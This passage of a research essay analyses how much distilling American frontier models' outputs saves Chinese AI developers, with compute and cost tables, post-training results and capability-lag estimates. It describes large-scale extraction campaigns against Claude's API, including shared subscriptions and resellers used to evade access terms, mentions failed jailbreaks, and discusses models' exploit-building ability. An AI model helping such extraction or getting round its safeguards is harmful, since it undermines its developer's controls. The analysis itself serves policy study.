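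The result changes once the teacher's compute counts. Suppose a developer distils a 70-billion-parameter teacher into an eight-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens, and that the teacher's own pretraining took 15.6 trillion tokens. Busbridge and colleagues distinguish four ways of counting, which give these totals by the simple rules for FLOP:

| What counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10²² |
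| Training the student and running the teacher | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Training the student and pretraining the teacher | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
| All three | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |

Running the teacher over the text takes about three times as much compute as training the student, and pretraining the teacher takes over a hundred times as much. Whenever the total included the teacher's pretraining, ordinary pretraining of the student gave better results for the same compute. A company that wants only one small model should therefore train it directly. Google has other uses for its large Gemini models, so it can distil them into Flash models without counting all of the teacher's compute toward the student.

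A developer that distils a rival's model uses its own chips only for the first row of the table. The experiments don't apply directly to that developer, because APIs rarely provide the teacher's probabilities. The experiments also measure how well the student predicts ordinary English web text, which is weak evidence of how well it would reason or use a computer. The finding most likely to carry over is that a teacher helps less as the student's own training grows, which would make a single saving factor misleading.

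### Replacing reinforcement learning

The clearest published saving in post-training comes from Alibaba. Its engineers took an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had already fine-tuned on a teacher's text and continued its training in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores every token the student writes. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the results:

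| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | 42.8% | 55.6% | |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning on every test with a tenth of the chip time, so it cut the compute for this stage by at least a factor of ten. The chip-hours presumably exclude the teacher's training. Distillation led by only two points on GPQA Diamond, compared with ten on the 2025 AIME, which again suggests that knowledge is harder to transfer than mathematical reasoning.

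The engineers also report that distillation increased the share of AIME problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning didn't. If so, distillation taught the model to solve new problems, and reinforcement learning only made it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. But distillation added only one problem on each 30-problem test, raising the share from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 test and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 test.

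*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the saving to the extra information in feedback on every token. It reports larger savings of 50 to 100 times for self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher using additional information, such as the correct solution. Fewer training steps account for a factor of seven to ten, and shorter texts and smaller batches account for the rest.

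Counting steps can exaggerate the compute saved, because a step with a teacher may take longer. *More Methods, Better Agents* (October 2026) compared self-distillation methods for agents with ordinary reinforcement learning in 12 combinations of model size and benchmark. With one method, generating the student's attempts averaged 218.0 seconds per step, against 124.9 for ordinary reinforcement learning, because the method also has to generate and verify continuations of the attempts. At that rate, a method that needed seven times fewer steps would reduce generation time by only about a factor of four. None of these methods used an outside teacher, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a stronger model's knowledge would add.

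The extra compute can be avoided. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) describes a method that combines both kinds of training, tested on a four-billion-parameter student with an eight-billion-parameter teacher. Running the teacher added little compute, and the student soon picked up the teacher's more concise reasoning, which saved more time than running the teacher took. But students did worse when their teacher had learned to write even shorter answers, although that teacher was about as accurate as the original.

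All these methods need the teacher's probabilities, so only developers that own their teacher or can download it can get these savings. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) still cites Alibaba's one-tenth figure as evidence of the savings, though it comes from a single small model in 2025.

For developers that have only a teacher's text, distillation may be better seen as preparation for reinforcement learning than as a replacement for it. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes from experience at the American start-up Zyphra that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big jumps in ability come from reinforcement learning afterwards. After reinforcement learning, Alibaba's eight-billion-parameter model, which had first been trained on a teacher's text, scored 67.6% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek's copy of Qwen2.5-32B,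 which had not, scored 47.0%. This fits Beren's account, although the smaller model also came from a newer generation with better pretraining.

There is even less evidence for agents with larger students. The OpenThoughts-Agent project nearly doubled the average score of its 32-billion-parameter student, but calculating a saving factor from that gain would also require knowing how much compute the same student needs to reach the same score without a teacher. Collecting agent sessions also takes more work than collecting answers. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the teacher has to produce a coherent series of actions, each based on what the computer returned after the last one, so someone also has to run the software the teacher operates.

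### The experiment nobody has published

No public experiment has trained a frontier-scale model twice, once with a stronger model's outputs and once without them. CNAS argues that outsiders can't do this for a Chinese developer's model because they lack the model as it was before distillation, its private training data and the outputs it learned from. It adds that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars today and, on Epoch AI's projections, more than a billion by 2027.

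Researchers could run a much cheaper, less ambitious version by downloading one large pretrained model, copying it and varying only the post-training. All of R1's post-training took 147,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek values at $294,000, so two runs on that scale would cost about $600,000, plus the price of the outputs and any trial runs. Leading developers' post-training has grown since then, and the experiment would miss whatever a teacher contributes to pretraining data. But it would test a student about 20 times larger than DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter one and show whether distillation's advantage shrinks as the student gets larger, as R1's development suggests it does.

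The result might also soon be out of date. CNAS notes that a good grader probably matters differently for problems that take ten million tokens to solve than for those that take ten thousand. The examples in DeepSeek's experiment averaged about five thousand tokens.

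## How much did the reported campaigns contribute to Chinese models?

Anthropic's counts of exchanges with Claude allow a rough estimate of how much text the developers collected and what it would have cost them to buy that text or generate it themselves. The counts don't show how much any Chinese model improved.

### From exchanges to tokens

In Interconnects, Lambert assumes that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The table adds a much lower assumption of 1,000:

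| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens at 1,000 each | At 10,000 each | At 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 28.8 billion | 288 billion | 720 billion |

If Lambert's assumption is right, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 164 to 410 billion tokens, and Alibaba collected 288 to 720 billion. The Olmo 3 team, which included Lambert, used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, and Lambert thinks ten times that many would be very reasonable. MiniMax and Alibaba would therefore have had plenty of text for fine-tuning a large model.

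The lower assumption allows for repetition, which may account for much of the text in an exchange. When an agent works on a task, its software usually sends the whole session so far with every request. If the agent reads a file at the start and then makes 30 more requests, the file appears in all of them. The American security agencies write of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which, taken literally, also suggests about a thousand tokens per exchange. But the phrase is loose enough to cover hundreds of billions of tokens. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 16 billion tokens, still nearly as many as in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

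The counts include only what Anthropic detected in these campaigns. CNAS thinks the true volume across American providers is far larger, and Anthropic later attributed another 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. On the other hand, some of the exchanges may have been ordinary work, and developers usually throw away part of what they collect.

CNAS also writes that even if the three developers Anthropic named in February had split the campaigns' tokens evenly, each share would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". It cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for that data. The estimate comes from *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, written in January 2025, which multiplied 800,000 examples by a guessed average of 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek has since reported an average of 5,355 tokens, which makes the total 4.3 billion. Epoch AI's later essay gives about 4 billion.

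An equal share of Lambert's rounded total of 150 to 400 billion tokens would be 12 to 31 times as large as that. But the developers didn't collect equal amounts. DeepSeek, which made R1, collected at most 3.75 billion tokens in the campaign Anthropic described, less than R1's fine-tuning data.

### The compute and the price

A developer that buys these tokens doesn't have to generate them on its own chips. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but if Claude uses 100 billion parameters per token, generating 410 billion tokens takes 2 × 100 billion × 410 billion ≈ 8 × 10²² FLOP, or about 2% of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for training R1. Alibaba's 720 billion tokens would take about 4%. If Claude were five times larger, the figures would be 10% and 18%. If Claude uses 100 billion parameters per token but each exchange is 1,000 tokens, Moonshot's and MiniMax's tokens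 would take less than 0.1%.

These percentages understate the chip time, because chips work inefficiently when they generate text. DeepSeek used about 5,000 chip-hours to create R1's fine-tuning data, or one chip-hour for every 860,000 tokens it kept. At that rate, adjusted for model size, a model with 100 billion active parameters (R1 has 37 billion) would need about 1.3 million chip-hours to generate 410 billion tokens, which is 44% of the chip time DeepSeek reported for training V3 and R1 together. This estimate is probably too high for the campaigns, because chips read prompts much faster than they write answers, and DeepSeek's figure presumably includes rejected attempts.

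Even so, 1.3 million chip-hours cost $2.6 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes. MiniMax's share would cost about $2 million. Denain and Wu report that the company spent $141 million on research and development compute in a year, so it could easily have afforded to generate that much text with its own model. Any large saving must therefore come from what the student learned from Claude's tokens that it couldn't have learned from its own tokens.

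Buying the tokens was cheap as well. Anthropic's list price for its mid-sized Sonnet models was $15 per million output tokens. In January 2025, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI charged $60 for o1, which serves here as a high estimate:

| Developer | 10,000 tokens per exchange, at $15 | 25,000 tokens, at $15 | 25,000 tokens, at $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $22,500 | $56,000 | $225,000 |
| Moonshot AI | $0.5 million | $1.3 million | $5.1 million |
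| MiniMax | $2.0 million | $4.9 million | $19.5 million |
| Alibaba | $4.3 million | $10.8 million | $43.2 million |

At $15 per million tokens, MiniMax's bill would be 1.4% to 3.5% of its yearly spending on research compute. The real bill was probably lower. Anthropic charged only $3 per million input tokens, so if nine tenths of the text was input, the bill would fall by almost three quarters. Developers could also avoid list prices. NSA, CISA and FBI describe teams sharing premium subscriptions that their companies bought in bulk, and SecureWorld reports that resellers known as "transfer stations" offered access at a fraction of the official price.

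### What the developers would otherwise have paid for

American developers spend heavily on human experts. According to Beren, companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by paying specialists in fields like medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren describes this as distilling from people, while Chinese developers distil from the American models.

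Worked solutions cost much less from a model than from human experts. If an expert charges $100 an hour and writes one solution in that time, 800,000 solutions, as many as R1's fine-tuning examples, would cost $80 million. At $15 per million tokens, a model would write solutions of R1's average length for eight cents each, or about $64,000 in total.

But few developers would pay $80 million if they lost access to Claude. DeepSeek made R1's examples with its own models, for about $10,000 in chip time. A developer can do the same for any problem that its model sometimes solves, by sampling many attempts and keeping the correct ones. A stronger teacher is worth much more where the developer's own model nearly always fails. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* cites the example of CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American models are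 far ahead. A developer could collect suitable problems, buy a frontier model's solutions and fine-tune on them to get started.

The need for outside data may also vary between companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent start-ups depend on distillation more than developers inside large technology groups, which can use data from their other businesses. It points out that Anthropic had not caught any developers inside these groups. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, one of China's largest technology groups, of the biggest campaign so far. Data from a group's other businesses, such as online shopping records, may not help much in training a programming agent.

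### MiniMax's and Z.ai's budgets

A teacher may also spare a developer some of its experiments, since its outputs show what works. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the accounts that MiniMax and Z.ai published before they went public in January 2026. They estimated the compute in each company's final training runs, converted it to dollars, and compared it with the total for research and development. Their shares for final runs, mentioned earlier, imply the following spending on everything else:

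| Company | Research and development compute | Share for final runs | Other spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, needed fewer experiments for each final training run than OpenAI, but they still spent most of their money on things other than final runs, which they should not have needed to do if copying were very cheap. For each dollar spent on final training, OpenAI spent $10.40 in total, Z.ai $8.10 and MiniMax $4.40. If copying explains the entire difference, it reduced the total by a factor of 1.3 at Z.ai and 2.4 at MiniMax. These factors would cover everything the companies learned from others, including from published papers and new staff.

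The estimates are rough. A large part of MiniMax's final-run compute went into a video model that Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share is 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, which includes OpenAI's share. That figure is too low, because the calculation removes video from the final runs but leaves video research in the total. Z.ai's accounts list what it paid outside providers for research compute but don't separately show the cost of its own research servers.

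The dates are a bigger problem. The agencies say MiniMax distilled Claude and Gemini in late 2025, around the end of the period its accounts cover. They date Z.ai's distillation to mid-2026, a year after its accounts end. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax's high share is consistent with its 13 million exchanges with Claude, but most of those exchanges probably came too late to affect the share. The accounts are better evidence of how the two companies worked before the reported campaigns.

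Later accounts might not settle the matter either. If a teacher's data let MiniMax train its final model with less compute, the share for final runs would fall, and the company would look less as if it had copied. If MiniMax instead saved money on generating data and spent it on more experiments, the share wouldn't change.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million, now a symbol of cheap Chinese AI, covers only the training of V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. People often attached the figure to R1, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes how that apparent efficiency set off a debate about whether China had found a superior way to develop AI. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, the $5.6 million includes pretraining, training on longer texts and post-training,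 which together took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek later said that R1's post-training cost another $294,000.

Epoch AI checked the figure and found it plausible. DeepSeek reported that its 2,048 chips processed a trillion tokens in 3.7 days, or about 180,000 chip-hours. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 2.7 million chip-hours and cost $5.3 million. It required 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6*ND* rule, so the chips ran at about 23% of their maximum speed. Epoch AI thought the cost was, if anything, high for a model of V3's design.

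The security agencies object that the figure leaves out distilled data, but as calculated earlier, buying such data would have added very little. Leaving out experiments matters much more. If V3's training run took the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as final runs did at OpenAI, the total was about $58 million, or about $25 million using MiniMax's share. SecureWorld points out that the agencies challenge the figure by citing DeepSeek's own technical report, without offering an independent calculation.

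Including the full cost of developing o1, the alleged teacher, would raise V3's cost to about $70 million. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $65 million at V3's price per FLOP. However, OpenAI built o1 for its own customers and would have spent that money anyway, and it is disputed whether DeepSeek learned from o1 at all.

None of these sums explains why V3 was so good for the compute it used. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* describes it as extremely good for its FLOP compared with similar models. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the difference to design improvements that Llama lacked. It knew less about V3's training data, but thought DeepSeek might have improved that too. The data included the web pages mentioned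 earlier that contained answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek would have got those answers for free, and nobody has measured how much they helped.

### Main cause or one of several

The US official quoted by AsiaOne regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The security agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and credit it with much shorter development times and lower spending.

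CNAS gives the most detailed argument for this view. It reasons that skilled companies in a ruthless market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if they ran such campaigns and the campaigns weren't worthwhile. They very likely were worthwhile, but even a small benefit could have made them so. If MiniMax's tokens cost a few per cent of its yearly spending on research compute, then an improvement worth slightly more than that would have justified buying them. The risk of bans and sanctions means the benefit had to be somewhat larger, though the companies may not have expected sanctions.

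CNAS also cites people in the Chinese industry. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, urged the country's developers to stop depending on shortcuts, and Zhang Chi, who used to work as an engineer at ByteDance, seemed to confirm that distillation is widespread. These remarks are good evidence that distillation is common, and Wang's suggests that it matters, but neither shows how much it matters.

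A stronger argument is that the benefits can spread. If one Chinese developer trains a model on Claude's outputs and publishes it, others can distil that model without using Claude themselves. The number of exchanges with Claude would then understate the total contribution. CNAS adds that a better model also produces better data for training the next one, so the gains may compound.

Lambert is more sceptical. He says DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look like a small team's experiment, with a negligible effect on V4, while MiniMax's and Moonshot's data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But he doesn't consider distillation crucial even for those two, because fitting a teacher's outputs into a training programme is a research problem and the developer still has to do its own reinforcement learning. In the later post, he argues that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement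 learning accounts for more of the final performance. He also thinks Fable 5 probably contributed nothing to Kimi K3, whereas the agencies say that Moonshot used Fable's outputs to train it.

Lambert wrote that post in reply to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had argued that distillation was moving into reinforcement learning and becoming more important. CNAS also thinks a strong American model is valuable as a grader. Lambert objects that grading by models is unreliable and that using the strongest models for it would cost too much. DeepSeek's numbers support him, because its reinforcement learning experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model involved at least 5.1 million attempts. Even if all 150,000 exchanges had been grading requests, they could have covered less than 3% of those attempts. DeepSeek might still have used Claude's grades to train its own grader, which would have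 required far fewer exchanges.

Beren goes further and argues that Chinese progress wouldn't slow much without American outputs. Without a teacher's traces, a model can still prepare for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning on the best of its own attempts, though this takes more compute. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, but it isn't a perfect example of a model without a teacher, because its pretraining data included those web pages with OpenAI's answers. In Beren's experience, getting the first few successes is usually easier than building a wide range of tasks that a model can't cheat on and checks that reliably recognise a correct answer.

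Both sides have a stake in this question. CNAS wants the US government to act against training on other developers' outputs, and Lambert and Beren have worked on models trained partly that way. But that work also gives Lambert and Beren the advantage of first-hand experience.

The two people familiar with Chinese developers who spoke to Reuters also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, testified to Congress that the campaigns "do not fully explain" China's progress. Chan lists more efficient models, smuggled chips and computing centres abroad among the likely causes. Chan cites Chinese developers' published methods for processing long texts with less compute and memory as evidence of real innovation.

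Chinese companies can also benefit from American models without training on their outputs. When a MiniMax engineer used Claude Code to fix a bug, the company benefited even if it never trained on the session. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer list this kind of help separately from distillation, alongside smuggled chips, espionage and training environments bought from American suppliers.

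It isn't clear that the gap had been narrowing for long, either. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In an April essay, it guesses that the lag stayed fairly steady because the ratio of American to Chinese compute did. The essay also quotes Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, as saying that the gap might be widening. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro have since come closer to the frontier than most earlier Chinese models.

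The disagreement over whether distillation is the main cause may depend on a fairly small difference in the compute saving factor. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of its rival's compute and makes up the whole difference by being more efficient. Efficiency gains multiply, so distillation contributes more than half only if its factor exceeds √10, or about 3.2. If the factor is 2, other improvements have to supply a factor of 5 and distillation is a secondary cause, but if it is 4, they have to supply only 2.5 and distillation is the main cause. If the developer makes up only a fivefold difference and remains somewhat behind, the threshold falls to about 2.2. Epoch AI's weak guess that distillation narrows the gap "several times" is too vague to show whether the true factor exceeds the threshold.

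## Can a developer that distils reach or pass the frontier?

Distillation can bring a trailing developer close to the frontier but not past it if the student model only copies its teacher, because pure imitation can't make the student better than the teacher. Few developers stop at imitation, so this limit doesn't rule out their passing the frontier.

The limit exists because a student that matched its teacher's probabilities perfectly would also make the teacher's mistakes, just as often. If the teacher solves 51% of a set of problems, the student would also solve 51%. Real students usually do a little worse. All the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored below R1 on every test DeepSeek reported.

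### How a student can get ahead

A developer can get around this limit by checking the teacher's answers, which removes the teacher's mistakes before the student can learn them. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 problems, a teacher solves 500 nine times in ten, another 300 one time in five, and the remaining 200 never, for an average of 51%. If the developer samples 16 solutions to each problem and keeps the correct ones, it will have at least one correct solution to about 792 problems. A student that learned to reproduce those solutions reliably would solve 79% of the set.

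The gain is smaller on new problems, since the student has to generalise from the solutions it saw. It may even be negligible, given that Guha and colleagues found no significant benefit from filtering answers. The student also remains unable to solve the 200 problems that the teacher never solves.

Learning from several teachers helps too. If one teacher scores 80% in programming and 50% in mathematics, and another scores the reverse, each averages 65%. A student that scores five points below the better teacher in each subject averages 75%. DeepSeek did something similar when it combined more than ten specialist models in V4. The US security agencies accuse both DeepSeek and Moonshot of using four families of American models.

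The developer can also continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student may solve problems that its teacher couldn't.

Lambert, writing in Interconnects, considers it unlikely that a Chinese developer will pass the American frontier by distilling, but says that calling it impossible is like saying Sonnet could never beat Opus. Opus is normally the largest of Anthropic's Claude models and Sonnet the mid-sized one, but for a time Sonnet was the better of the two, which Lambert attributes largely to good distillation from Opus. Lambert thinks the Sonnet model that did this was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. According to Epoch AI, it scored 130 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, while Claude 3 Opus, from that March, scored about 127.

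The example is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic hasn't published how it trained Sonnet. Lambert writes that leading developers keep some models unreleased and use them to generate training data. If Sonnet learned from an unreleased version of Opus, it may have beaten the Opus sold to customers without beating the version it learned from. A Chinese developer can learn only from models sold to customers.

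### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it can already do, a student that has surpassed its teacher may soon run out of room to improve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning has roughly this limit. The paper measures the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, known as pass@*k*. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had enough attempts.

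For example, a base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 50%, the model does fifty times better with one attempt, but its chance of success in 256 attempts rises only from 92% to nearly 100%. Training can also make the model stop using unusual approaches that occasionally worked on other problems. If the base model never solves a problem, reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce.

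Distilled models, by contrast, solved more problems than their base models even with many attempts, which suggests that the teacher's traces taught them new ways of reasoning. Alibaba's experiment with its eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, described earlier, had a similar result, though the difference was one problem per test.

Other researchers disputed the conclusion about reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues objected that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. When they counted only solutions with sound reasoning, the base models lost their advantage. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the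 starting model had failed on every attempt. The starting model was one of the small Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so a distilled model gained new abilities without further use of its teacher.

These experiments used small models, and nobody knows how far the results carry over to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Even if reinforcement learning can't add new abilities, a student could still pass its teacher on most tests just by becoming more reliable, because most tests count a model's first attempt. The same limit would also hold back the leading developers, who depend on reinforcement learning too.

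### What transfers poorly

Early studies of distillation from commercial models were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On benchmarks, however, the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks well represented in their training data. They had picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but were no more accurate than before. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers should focus on building better base models.

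Reasoning traces partly changed this, because they teach methods that a student model can apply to new problems. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model came close to R1 in mathematics. But DeepSeek started from a much better base model than anyone outside the leading companies had in 2023, so its success partly supports the 2023 advice to build better base models.

Factual knowledge is still hard to transfer, as the GPQA Diamond results suggested. R1's fine-tuning examples contained only 0.03% as many tokens as V3's pretraining data, too few to cover most of the facts a model learns in pretraining. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may be more likely to do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than on tasks in general.

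Skills that the developer's prompts didn't call for transfer poorly for the same reason, and some prompts get no useful reply. If Claude refuses to write exploits, for example, a developer can't collect any from it to train on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was far behind American models at exploiting software flaws, and the headline suggests that distillation may explain why. But the measurement is rough, because CAISI based its preliminary estimate of K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

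Another Chinese model shows that a developer can acquire such skills anyway. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected organisations, was the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do this too about five months later. Z.ai could hardly have collected many exploits from Claude, since Mythos Preview wasn't on general sale and simple jailbreaks failed against the Claude models that had safeguards. GLM-5.3 may have learned general programming from American models, but Z.ai probably developed much of its hacking skill itself.

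Long tasks are also difficult because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 32 steps in a row 72% of the time, but a model that gets each step right 97% of the time does so only 38% of the time. A student that is almost as good as its teacher at each step can therefore be far worse at the whole task, unless it has learned to detect and correct its own mistakes, which mostly takes practice.

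In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a difference of this kind by comparing models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. One of the long attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

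The gap may already have shrunk. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model, released in October, matched Anthropic's, released in June, on three new and better-defended simulated networks. That is a lag of about four months on long tasks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

### Tests on tasks that developers can't see

Kratsios argued in the White House memorandum that distilled models only appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks. Testing this claim requires tasks that neither the distilled model nor its developer has seen.

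*How far behind are open models*, an analysis from the WeirdML benchmark team, compares open models, whose weights anyone can download, with the frontier on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Counting only Chinese models hardly changes the recent results. Chinese models therefore look closer to the frontier on public benchmarks than they are, as Kratsios said.

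Distillation is only one possible reason. A developer that practises on published tests, or fails to remove their questions from its training data, would produce the same pattern without a teacher model. Part of the difference may come from how the models are tested. Several testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

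CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The evaluation included two sets of unpublished tasks: PortBench, CAISI's own software engineering test, and a restricted set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. On the puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, according to figures quoted in a comment on the WeirdML team's analysis. Opus 4.6 was only two months older than V4 Pro.

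Epoch AI gave six models 11 assignments of the kind its staff do, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open models struggled even with these tasks.

But Chinese models don't always do worse on unseen tasks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested models on ten security flaws that the testers had found themselves and never published, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. A model passed only if it found the flaw and exploited it. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, its alleged teacher, and so did Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. A small Qwen model that can run on a laptop also beat Opus 4.6 on some of the flaws.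 Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still did better than GLM-5.1.

This is good evidence that a Chinese model can beat a slightly older American one on work that nobody could have prepared for, but weaker evidence that a student beat its teacher. Nobody has shown that Z.ai trained GLM-5.1 on Opus 4.6, and the two teachers that the US security agencies list for Z.ai, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both came out after GLM-5.1. Ten flaws are also a small sample, and on AISI's larger set of tasks the newer GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.6.

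### How far behind Chinese models are

A lag can look backward or forward. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was where the trailing developer is now. The forward-looking lag is how long the trailing developer will take to get to where the frontier is now, which nobody can measure until it gets there. If the leaders are speeding up, the forward-looking lag is longer. Published figures are nearly all backward-looking:

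| Date | Measure | Trailing model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| January to May 2026 | The same index (Epoch AI) | Best open models | 4 months on average |
| May 2026 | Nine benchmarks (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
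| July 2026 | Long simulated attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index (Mantell and Stewart) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The estimated gap depends heavily on the index used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) puts Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind at its release on one index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary calculation of Epoch AI's index. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, at which Chinese models are strong. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Raschka's figure of three months for K3.1 Pro comes from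 a different Artificial Analysis index.

The cybersecurity figure comes from comparing GLM-5.3 with the American models that score just below and just above it. GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (162, April 2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the same range, but some scores in the index are based on only a few tests.

The lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka counts from the day a developer publishes a model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4, when Moonshot published its weights. The same model was 93 days behind on December 3, because a trailing developer's lag grows by a day every day until it releases something better.

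### Where the months go

A developer that relies on a rival's model has to wait for the rival to release it. It then has to collect outputs, train on them, and test and release the result. If these steps take *c*, *t* and *r* months, the lag on the day of release is

lag = *c* + *t* + *r* − *g*

where *g* is what the developer adds through its own work, measured in months of frontier progress. A student that merely equals its teacher has a *g* of zero.

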